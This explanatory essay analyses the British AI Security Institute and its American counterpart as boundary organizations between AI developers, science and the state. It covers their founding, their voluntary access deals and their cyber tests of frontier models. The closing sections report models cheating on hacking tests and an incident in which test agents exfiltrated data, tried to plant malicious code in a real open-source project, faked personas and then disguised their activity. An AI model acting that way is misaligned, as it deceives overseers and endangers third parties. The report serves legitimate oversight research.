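# Government AI safety institutes as boundary organizations between AI developers, science and the state

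## Boundary organizations and the two government institutes

A government AI safety institute is a public body whose staff test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and tell their government what those models can do and how well their safeguards hold. Britain founded the first one in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one has changed its name twice and since the autumn of 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Frontier models belong to the companies that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the institutes can test most models before release only because these developers agree to it.

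The institutes' tests are scientific work that other scientists can judge, but politicians pay for them and want to act on the results. Scholars of science policy call a body in this position a boundary organization. It works between science and politics, includes people from both, and answers to both. The term comes with a theory of why some of these organizations keep the trust of both sides, which can be compared with what has happened to the two institutes.

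### Guston's model

David Guston, a policy scholar then at Rutgers University, built on an older idea called boundary work. Sociologists had argued that no fixed essence or method separates science from everything else, and that people draw the line in particular circumstances and for their own ends. Guston (2001) recounts in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* that sociologists first used the idea to explain how scientists defend their authority against fraud and pseudo-science. Researchers later applied it to regulatory agencies and their scientific advisers and found, contrary to what many advisers would have expected, that blurring the line between advice and politics could lead to more productive policy than keeping the two strictly apart.

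Guston thought that a line people can move so easily is also a risk. Scientists may unthinkingly copy the habits of politics (the politicization of science), and politicians may do the same with the habits of science. The first happens when a tester softens a finding because the ministry has a trade deal to announce, and the second when a minister lets a laboratory's cut-off score settle how much danger the public should accept. Guston worried about this instability, and he wanted something that would steady the line without cutting science off from politics. He did not assume that science starts out free of values, or politics free of reason.

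His answer was a type of organization that meets three criteria. It gives people on both sides the opportunity to make and use boundary objects. It brings those people together with professionals who mediate between them. It has separate lines of accountability to politics and to science.

A boundary object is something that different groups share but each uses for its own purposes. *Visual brokerage*, a paper on presenting research in pictures, quotes the original definition, in which such objects belong to several social worlds and "satisfy the informational requirements of each of them". A report on a model test could be one. A minister might read it to decide whether to warn hospitals, a computer scientist to study the method, and the developer's engineers to find faults to fix.

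*Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, which Cash, Clark and colleagues, including Guston, published in 2003, restated the criteria with a somewhat different emphasis. In the passage, which the Canadian group ResearchImpact quotes at length, the mediators hold specialized roles inside the organization, and the two sides use boundary objects to produce information together. A laboratory that runs its tests alone and then sends the results to a ministry would not meet this last requirement, because the results are a boundary object of sorts but nobody from the ministry helped produce them.

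### Why two masters might be steadier than one

Guston claims that accountability to both sides prevents trouble, though it might seem likely to cause it. To explain why, he borrowed principal-agent theory from economics and political science. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who carries it out and answers to the principal for it. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does. Once paid, agents can slack or do other work they prefer, and the principal may never find out. Economists call this moral hazard. The problem is acute for politicians who fund research, since few of them can tell a productive laboratory from an idle one.

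Guston (1999), in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, applied this idea to the US National Institutes of Health, the federal government's medical research agency. Politicians wanted proof that its laboratories were productive, so they gave researchers specific incentives to turn discoveries into countable innovations. The incentives disturbed an earlier settlement about where politics stopped and science began, raising questions about how far a government biologist should think about commercial use and who should decide. An Office of Technology Transfer, which worked to move inventions from the laboratories into use, came to handle such questions routinely. Guston argues that the office stabilized the new boundary because it successfully acted as an agent for both politicians and scientists at the same time.

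In outline, a boundary organization answers to scientists and ministers, who want different things from it and can each harm it. If its staff bend their findings to please ministers, scientists stop believing the findings and stop lending their names and time. If staff follow their own curiosity and ignore ministers, the organization loses its funding. Staff who want it to survive therefore have a self-interested reason to resist pressure from either side.

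Guston had one case and hypothesized that such bodies are common. A workshop at Rutgers in December 1999 then examined five more candidates. The Belfer Center's *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2000) records that the participants found the concept useful, though they had gathered the cases because they looked like boundary organizations. The workshop is evidence that the description fits some bodies, but it is a weak test of whether dual accountability causes stability.

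*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) details two cases that illustrate the mechanism. The Pacific ENSO Applications Center forecasts El Niño's effects for Hawaii, Guam and other islands. It answers to the US government's ocean and weather agency through funding contracts, and to local water managers and emergency officials, who can stop working with it if the forecasts are no use to them. In southwest Nebraska, farmers, state officials and federal and university scientists have built models of a shrinking aquifer together since the 1970s. Their go-betweens are the manager of a water district, who answers to voters and state agencies, and a county extension agent, who answers to a local advisory committee and the state university. Some water districts in Texas had no comparable go-between. By the late 1990s their managers wanted to limit pumping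 but lacked the evidence to convince the people who elected them.

In each of the working cases, both parties had a sanction they could use. The forecasters' users could stop using the forecasts, and the funding agency could end the contract. Where one party has no usable sanction, accountability to that party is only nominal, and the argument for stability no longer holds. Politicians have a clear sanction over an AI institute, since they set its budget and can appoint or dismiss its head. Scientific peers have less direct sanctions, such as rejecting a paper, declining a job, or telling journalists that a result does not hold up.

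### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Guston's criteria describe how an organization is built, but they do not settle whether anyone should believe or act on what it produces. For that, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* gives three qualities that information needs to influence what people do, and the longer 2002 working paper defines them.

Credibility is whether people judge the technical evidence and arguments to be scientifically adequate. Most people cannot check this themselves, so they rely on proxies such as who took part, whether interested parties influenced the result, and whether the organization has been right before. Salience is whether the findings are relevant to a decision and arrive in time for it. A farmer deciding when to plant needs to know the date of the rains more than the total rainfall, and needs to know it before planting. Legitimacy is whether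 those affected see the work as unbiased, fair and respectful of differing interests and values. They consider who was included, who was left out, and who made that choice.

Cash and colleagues insist that these are judgments by particular people, not properties of the information itself. In their example of an aquifer, officials in the state capital trust the state geological survey because it employs the best geologists and its work is peer reviewed, while landowners above the aquifer distrust it because its geologists do not know the local ground. Whether a report is credible therefore depends on who is reading it, and the same goes for an AI test read by a security official, a professor of biology and a company's chief scientist.

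They also argue that each quality has a threshold, and that a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific survey, lacked salience. The governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions the scientists had chosen, and largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had problems with legitimacy in its early years. Its designers had focused on credibility, with peer review and careful vetting of participants, and people from developing countries began to ask why so few of their own scientists were involved. The thresholds vary with the issue and over time. The paper gives no way to measure them in advance, so there is a danger of inferring them from the outcome, by assuming that any report that was ignored must have fallen below one of them.

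Making scientific advice more useful, credible or fair can weaken it in another of these respects. If decision makers help choose the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders will be more likely to suspect political influence. If scientists exclude decision makers to protect their independence, they may spend two years on a question that no minister needs answered. Including more groups can make the process fairer but leave it so unfocused that the result doesn't help anyone make a decision. These trade-offs are common but not inevitable. The island forecasters used local managers' own data, which made the forecasts more useful, more believable to residents, and fairer in their eyes.

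Secrecy can bring salience and credibility into conflict for an AI institute. Suppose that two weeks before a model's release, testers find that it gives real help with a difficult step in making a pathogen. They write a secret report describing the step, the prompts that got past the model's safeguards, and the share of attempts that succeeded. The report is highly salient to a minister because it is specific and there is still time to contact the company. But a biologist outside government cannot see the tasks or the scoring, and cannot tell whether the testers compared the model with an ordinary search engine, so she has to decide whether to trust the findings based on the institute's reputation.

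Publishing everything would let her check the work, but it would also give the dangerous details to anyone who wanted them. Publishing after a year, when the company has withdrawn the model, would be safer but too late for the minister's decision. The obvious compromise is a short public summary without the dangerous parts, though how much credibility it adds depends on how much of the method it still describes. Secrecy also affects legitimacy, because a rival company will want to know whether its own model was treated the same way and cannot find out from a secret report.

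The 2003 paper names three functions that help an organization manage such conflicts. Communication means frequent two-way exchange, so that a minister's question can shape a test before the testers run it. Translation means making each side intelligible to the other. *Volcano alert level systems*, a study of eruption warnings that draws on the same work, describes it as putting scientific terms into everyday language so that everyone involved understands why a finding is credible. For an AI test, that might mean turning a success rate on hacking exercises into a statement about which kinds of criminals could now break into which kinds of companies. Mediation means handling open conflicts of interest, for instance over what to publish and when. According to ResearchImpact, mediation makes the boundary selectively porous, and it works by making the process more transparent. That transparency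 is hard to reconcile with secret tests.

The evidence for this framework is broad but of one kind. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, the 2003 paper drew on more than 30 case studies. The four fields in the working paper are water management, climate forecasting, crop research and fisheries, where findings are rarely state secrets and a single company seldom owns what is being studied. Scholars of international relations also have doubts about whether the concept suits the bodies they study, as *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* shows.

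### The British and American institutes

Both institutes originally had "AI Safety Institute" in their names, and both have since dropped it. The British government changed "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025. Its register attributes the old institute's closure that day to the name change and lists the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the parent body. The institute's focus also narrowed. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, the government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It named as partners the defence ministry's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community, and announced a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. These bodies can use secret findings and often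 prefer them.

Official pages contradict one another about AISI's parent department, but the best answer is the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. AISI previously belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up in July 2026, sharing out its functions. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) said AISI was moving to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. These statements are compatible because the government created that office to house the Prime Minister's staff together with the core functions of the Cabinet Office. The AI Security Institute's own website still listed the old department in October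 2026, but in November its page on the government website listed it as part of the Cabinet Office.

The move brought AISI's testers organizationally closer to the Prime Minister. It also put them in the same office as an AI Taskforce whose job is to use AI for economic growth and spread it through the public services. The UK government did not say that the Taskforce would direct AISI, but the people who look for problems in AI models now work in the same office as the people charged with getting those models into use.

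The American institute has remained under the Department of Commerce through two changes of name, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and CAISSI in the autumn of 2026. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies about $80 million a year for AISI. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If that is right, CAISSI has an informal line of accountability to the White House in addition to its formal one through the Department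 of Commerce.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Names | AI Safety Institute (November 2023 to February 2025); AI Security Institute, AISI (since) | US AI Safety Institute (to June 2025); CAISI (June 2025 to autumn 2026); CAISSI (since) |
| Parent department | Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026; Cabinet Office since | Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology |
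| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, by AISI's own count | "Tiny", in the Associated Press's description, which gives no number |
| Budget | About $80 million a year, from the Associated Press's ratio | $10 million a year |
| Power to compel developers | None | None |

The last row matters most. Neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model, delay its release or fix it. Both rely on voluntary access, which developers grant by agreement and can withdraw. AISI does have the "priority access to top models" that it advertises to potential recruits, but only with the companies' agreement.

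Open-weight models are an exception, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. AISI's staff have compared open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones on hacking tasks, and found that the open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. They needed nobody's permission to run the open models. But the lag they found means that the newest capabilities appear first in closed models, and testing any model before release always requires the developer's consent.

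### A third party

Formally, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has much of what Guston required of a boundary organization. It is part of the government, and ministers control its budget. Its researchers publish in scientific journals, where their peers can criticize the work, including a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. Its reports can serve as boundary objects between officials and scientists. But AISI lists the previous employers of its senior staff as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and it tests the models of the first two.

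Industry has been involved with boundary organizations before. One of the five candidates at the Rutgers workshop was the Health Effects Institute, which supports and reviews research relevant to air pollution rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry it regulates fund the institute jointly. The Belfer Center report still counts it as a body between politics and science. But researchers who doubt a finding about exhaust fumes can check it by buying a car or putting a sensor over a road, whereas nobody outside an AI company can independently test a closed model before its release.

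The developers are hard to place in Guston's scheme. They are not the institutes' political principals, and they do not formally delegate any task to the institutes. They employ many of the best scientists in the field, so they are peers of a kind, but with a large financial interest in the result. They are also among the parties whom the findings affect, so their view of whether a test was fair counts towards its legitimacy. A developer that dislikes how an institute behaves can decline to send its next model, which is as strong a sanction as any principal has. Guston's argument for stability depends on two sides that pull against each other. It does not cover a body that answers to both sides but studies something owned by a third party accountable to neither.

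## The founding of the British institute and its voluntary access to models

### From taskforce to institute

The British institute grew out of a temporary team in the science ministry. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute's origin to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of AI progress surprised even them. In April 2023 his government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with a budget of £100 million, and later appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair. If the newspaper's account is right, the leaders of three companies whose models the institute would test helped persuade the government to set it up.

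When Hogarth arrived in June, the ministry had one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his doctorate to join. Eleven weeks later the team, newly renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, published its first progress report, which said its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Some had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, others at non-profit safety groups. By the end of October, Hogarth (2023) reported 150 years of combined experience and 11 partner organisations. One early partner, ARC Evals, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Another, the security firm Trail of Bits, assigned its part of the work to Heidy Khlaaf, who had led a safety evaluation while at OpenAI. Few people in 2023 knew how to test a frontier model, and many of those the Taskforce found had learned by working at or with the companies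 that built them.

The Taskforce argued that a "neutral third party" had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be assessing themselves. Sunak announced a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, on 26 October and launched it on 2 November, the second day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The government created it without an Act of Parliament. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, presented Parliament with a policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), and the Taskforce became the institute that day.

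In the paper, the government wrote that the institute "is not a regulator". It would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. These limits made it easier for developers to cooperate, since they did not risk a ban by letting the institute test their models.

### Ties to the state and to science

Political accountability was ordinary. The ministry's most senior civil servant answered for the Taskforce's spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and ministers answered to Parliament. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the science secretary, and he stayed on as chair of the institute. The government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. By May 2026, according to The New York Times, the government had backed the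 institute with £360 million.

Parliament's committees could question ministers, but mostly after the government had made its decisions. On the day of the launch, Donelan (2023) told the chair of the House of Lords communications committee what the institute would do, in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. In a later hearing, according to a transcript published by the UK Parliament, a committee chair pressed another minister, Viscount Camrose, on the government's turn towards safety. Camrose conceded that the tone of the government's earlier policy paper on AI had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, and pointed to the Taskforce and the institute as part of the effort since then.

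The outside advisers were a weaker link to science than their reputations suggest. The government chose all seven members of the Taskforce's first advisory board, which the institute inherited. Two were AI researchers: Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had once run a safety team at OpenAI. Three held national security posts, among them the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The other two were a senior doctor and the Prime Minister's representative for the summit.

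Scientists had more influence through the institute's staff and its published work. Yarin Gal, the Taskforce's research director, kept his post at Oxford. techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, named Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield as notable hires in its summary, *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024). By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff, with Jade Leung as chief technology officer, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. It had also published its first test results and released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use and examine. Critics can use the software to rerun tests, which is a more practical check on the institute than an advisory board that meets in private.

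The institute also funds outside research on keeping advanced AI under human control through its Alignment Project, which was supporting 60 projects in eight countries by February 2026. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) put the fund at over £27 million, of which OpenAI was contributing about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth. Microsoft also contributed. The money pays for grants, not for testing OpenAI's models, but some of the scientists best placed to criticize both the institute and OpenAI may receive money from both.

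Institute staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times found that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some called their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave, perhaps for a company whose model they have tested. The Taskforce applied the civil service's standard rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs taken after leaving. After joining, Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic when the company was worth about $4 billion. As of May 2026, it could soon be worth $900 billion.

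By then Leung was also advising the Prime Minister on AI, and the institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, had come from GCHQ. An adviser who runs the technical work can explain a test result to the Prime Minister directly. Guston's model, however, calls for separate lines of accountability to politics and to science, and both ran through Leung.

### What the companies promised

Companies first promised access before the institute existed. Sunak announced that leading companies would give the Taskforce "priority access" to their systems. The Frontier AI Taskforce described the commitment, from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, as "deep model access" that would let its researchers evaluate models without constraint.

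At Bletchley, ten developers (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) joined a group of governments in a statement on testing, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). They recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. The statement did not commit any company to hand over a model. The governments acknowledged a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". That wording suited the US government better than the British, since most of the developers were American. However, the statement also preserved the responsibilities of countries where companies deploy the models.

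Ministers described the outcome in stronger terms than the institute's founding paper did. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that until then only the companies had tested the safety of new models, and that this had to change. In a statement to the UK Parliament, a minister welcomed the companies' commitments to work with the institute so that it could test their frontier models before deployment. But in the founding paper, published on the same day as the summit statement, the government wrote only that it "will seek" to have the Taskforce's access extended to the institute.

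The companies may have promised more in private, but later accounts disagree even on which companies did, which makes it hard to hold any of them to it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies the social effects of AI, named Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. China Daily, relaying a Financial Times report, listed Meta but not Anthropic.

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute and one of three civil society representatives at the summit table, praised the plan for testing before release. She also warned, in Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), against further entrenching a handful of private companies. She was concerned about legitimacy, because the parties that decided how to test the models were largely governments and the companies that owned them.

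### What the institute received

The AI Safety Institute announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before deployment. At about the same time, the Financial Times reported friction with the companies, which, according to China Daily's summary, wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, and urged it to work faster. The government replied, in a statement quoted in MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*, that it would share findings with developers "as appropriate" and would expect them to act on any risks before launch. It had no power to enforce that expectation. Marc Warner, head of the London company Faculty AI, told The Guardian that the institute might face a backlog, and he proposed that it set standards for others to test against.

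By May, critics were instead accusing companies of holding models back. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) cited press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give the British institute the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. The British institute published its first results that same month, from tests in April on models that were already public and that it could have tested without early access.

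Access seems to have widened after that. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported that officials said the institute had tested 16 models, including one from OpenAI, and that companies were willing to give access because the institute was "world leading". The total does not show how many models the institute tested before their release.

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving the institute prior access. That August a cross-party group of 60 parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its international safety pledges. In *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (2025) contrasted Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic, which he described as building "cosier relationships" with testing bodies. The episode showed that a large developer could release an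 important model without the institute's involvement and face little more than public criticism.

### The memoranda and their silences

From February 2025 the government published a series of agreements with individual developers. The first, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), committed the two parties to continuing their research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, but contains no promise of access to any model. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is more tentative, in that the parties' work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute.

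Google DeepMind went further in December 2025, nine months after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company gives the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" for the agreement's 36-month term. All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. In May 2026, Microsoft followed with *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which announced that the company would work with the institute to test Microsoft's frontier models and assess their safeguards.

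The published texts leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the tests. The table compares the two memoranda that cover Anthropic and Google DeepMind with what others have reported about the institute's practice.

| Term | Anthropic and Google DeepMind memoranda | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | "Priority" access for Google DeepMind's models, with no number of days or weeks | The institute released findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it |
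| Depth of access | No list of what testers receive | Usually prompting alone in 2024, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute; no information on how developers train top models in 2026, according to The New York Times |
| Versions without safeguards | No term | Testers attack models with safeguards switched on; the memoranda do not settle whether they also receive versions without them |
| Confidentiality of findings | No term | The institute keeps much of its research private and shares it with certain agencies and companies |
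| Developer's right to see a text before publication | No term | The institute gives developers its results so that they can fix faults |

These gaps affect what a test result means. If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, testers who have only the public version cannot easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. Testing a version without safeguards would show which. Timing matters because a developer can still change a model after the tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which the institute examines one version while the public uses another that behaves differently because of small changes.

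A developer's right to read a report in advance lets its engineers catch errors and point out details that would help an attacker, but it also lets the company ask for softer wording. The memoranda leave room for binding agreements, so separate contracts may limit this right or set the other terms. Without published terms, readers cannot tell whether a change corrected an error or was a concession to the developer.

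The memoranda also cover commercial work alongside testing. Anthropic and the government agreed to explore using AI to improve online public services, and Google agreed to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments. The Google DeepMind memorandum states that participation will not help or harm the company in competition for contracts. Even so, the minister responsible for the institute was asking the same companies for models to test and for help in modernising the state. Tech Policy Press' *UK deepens dependence on US tech with new OpenAI partnership* criticised the OpenAI agreement for the state's wider reliance on US technology companies.

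### From safety to security

In February 2025, the government renamed the institute on the day it published the Anthropic memorandum. The institute's remit had included security from the start, along with "societal impacts": biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects, and damage to democracy and to trust in institutions. When ministers announced the new name, they did not list bias, discrimination or privacy among the security risks.

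The institute kept studying some of the older subjects. It later published work on political persuasion, and in 2026 The New York Times reported that it was still studying the manipulation of human behaviour and whether models act differently when they recognise a test. Those subjects fit a security remit, because a hostile state could use persuasive AI, and a model that behaves well only under test endangers whoever relies on it. Bias, such as a recruitment tool marking down women's applications, is much harder to describe as a security threat.

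Peter Kyle, then science secretary, also gave an economic reason for the renaming, arguing that the institute would help "grow the economy". *UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand* (Coulter, 2025) reported his argument alongside the new Labour government's retreat from calls to regulate AI. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported the renaming and the Anthropic deal together. The Conservative government had already linked testing to growth in 2023, when it wrote that making AI safer would pave the way for wider adoption.

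Before the change, some analysts faulted the early institutes for neglecting fairness and bias, and others for neglecting competitiveness and innovation (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The Ada Lovelace Institute, which shared the first concern, had objected nine months before the renaming that existing tests were particularly poor at assessing effects on minoritised communities. It had also asked the British institute to study AI products in the settings where people use them. The government instead narrowed the British institute's remit. This probably made the institute more useful to the security agencies, but it gave people worried about discrimination less reason to regard the institute as working for them.

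### Does dependence soften the findings?

Suppose the institute is about to report that one developer's new model helps hackers more than any rival's does. The developer objects, and it will have another model ready in four months. The testers know that if the developer withholds that model, they will have nothing to tell ministers about the system ministers most want to understand. Even if nobody makes a threat, the testers may choose milder words, drop the comparison with rivals, or put the result in a private report, and each of these choices can look reasonable at the time.

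Araujo and colleagues write that the institutes' relationship with industry has been productively close but "might affect their impartiality". The Ada Lovelace Institute spoke with dozens of people in the field, and many evaluators told it that current testing practices suited companies better than the public or regulators. Their comments are evidence about the choice of tests across the industry, but the Ada Lovelace Institute gave no example of the British institute softening a finding.

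Pressure could also come from the ministers to whom the institute answers. Ministers who want a company's investment and software have their own reasons to avoid a quarrel with it, so they may push the institute in the same direction as the developer. In Guston's account, by contrast, the political and scientific sides check each other.

Defenders of the voluntary system reply that cooperation gets testers more than a legal order would, because it is much easier to compel a company to hand over a model than to make it explain odd behaviour, lend staff or repair a fault within days. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, told The New York Times that developers try to fix what his team finds and report back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," he said. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the institute access to Mythos, a model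 it had withheld from the public. No other government body outside the United States received it. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude, so finding faults has not by itself ended its access.

This is good evidence that the institute can criticize developers, but it doesn't fully answer the dependence argument. A finding that every model has gaps puts no company at a disadvantage to its rivals. A ranking that put one company last would be a harder test of independence. Davies did tell the newspaper that his team had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. But when the team got a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax in front of a reporter, the newspaper agreed to withhold the system's name for safety reasons. That decision may well have been prudent, but it also spared the developer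 embarrassment.

It is also hard to establish that voluntary cooperation gives deeper access than legal powers would. After nearly three years of cooperation, the British institute's researchers still received no information about how developers train their top models, which is part of what the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a law to secure. Britain has never compelled developers to give access, so it has no record of its own to compare. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that drug companies help regulators design clinical trials even though the regulators can refuse to approve the drug, so cooperation can survive legal powers in medicine. But medicines regulators control entry to a market, while the British institute often wants to see a model before its developer has decided to sell it.

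Either side would have better evidence if there were a public record of which models the institute requested and which it received, or drafts of a report from before and after the developer read it. In 2024 the public learned from press reports, not from the institute, that three of four developers had withheld models.

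## British tests of frontier models and their standing with scientists

Other scientists judge AISI by its published tests, which are also evidence of how it treats the companies it depends on. Its testing procedure is clearest in the April 2026 test of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public.

### From access to a published result

AISI has tested models for hacking ability since 2023. Its staff began by putting questions to chatbots and built harder tasks as the models improved. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task that AISI gave Mythos. In one kind, capture-the-flag, the model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text called the flag. Scoring takes little judgment, since the model either has the flag or doesn't. No model could complete AISI's expert-level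 tasks before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded at them 73% of the time.

These tasks test one skill at a time, whereas someone attacking a company has to string together dozens of steps across many machines. To measure that ability, AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network for testing attacks. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The testers gave Mythos access to the network, directed it to attack, and allowed it 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) in each of ten attempts.

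Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of the ten attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the range's ordinary computers, so AISI drew no conclusion about how well it could attack the equipment.

A model's score for hacking ability is relevant to whom the developer should allow to use the model, but unlike a gap in safeguards, it does not identify a flaw for engineers to repair. The score also matters to anyone with a network to protect. AISI ended its report with advice for them, such as installing security updates and controlling who can log in to which systems, and referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency.

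OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed the same range in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May AISI tested a later version of Mythos, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

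### What three successes in ten can show

One success is enough to show that a model can complete a task, which was the main news in April, but ten attempts are too few to show how often it can. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and about 26% to 88% for six in ten. If the April and May versions of Mythos were equally good, a gap this large would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. The case for a real improvement rests more on results having improved on both test ranges than on the count from either one. GPT-5.5's two successes against Mythos's three are no evidence about which model is better at hacking.

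The scores on the smaller tasks also need careful interpretation. According to Digital Watch, AISI's report on GPT-5.5 gave pass rates on expert-level tasks of 71.4% for that model and 68.6% for Mythos. Mythos had scored 73% in the April report. A different mix of tasks could easily explain the drop, but it is larger than the gap between the two models, so neither company has a strong claim to first place.

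An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate. Five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, would give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may set off an alarm. AISI pointed out that The Last Ones had no active defenders, lacked defensive software that real networks often have, and did not penalise the model for actions that would trigger alerts.

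All of this made the range easier than many real targets. But the token limit probably held Mythos back, since it was still making progress as it neared 100 million tokens. The evidence supports little beyond AISI's conclusion that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether a well-defended network would withstand an attack.

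A score also means less if the model broke the rules to get it. On 21 July AISI reported that every model it tested sometimes cheated in its hacking tests. It defined cheating as taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly forbidden. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat 12.6% of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

### The July runs on the live internet

Four days later, agents in AISI's own tests began to act against real people and organisations. An agent here is a model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff were comparing a new range with an existing one, in 122 runs across seven models. They had given the agents open internet access to let them download tools. They had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block help with hacking, to measure the most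 the models could do. AISI described both choices as common practice in the field.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They later identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

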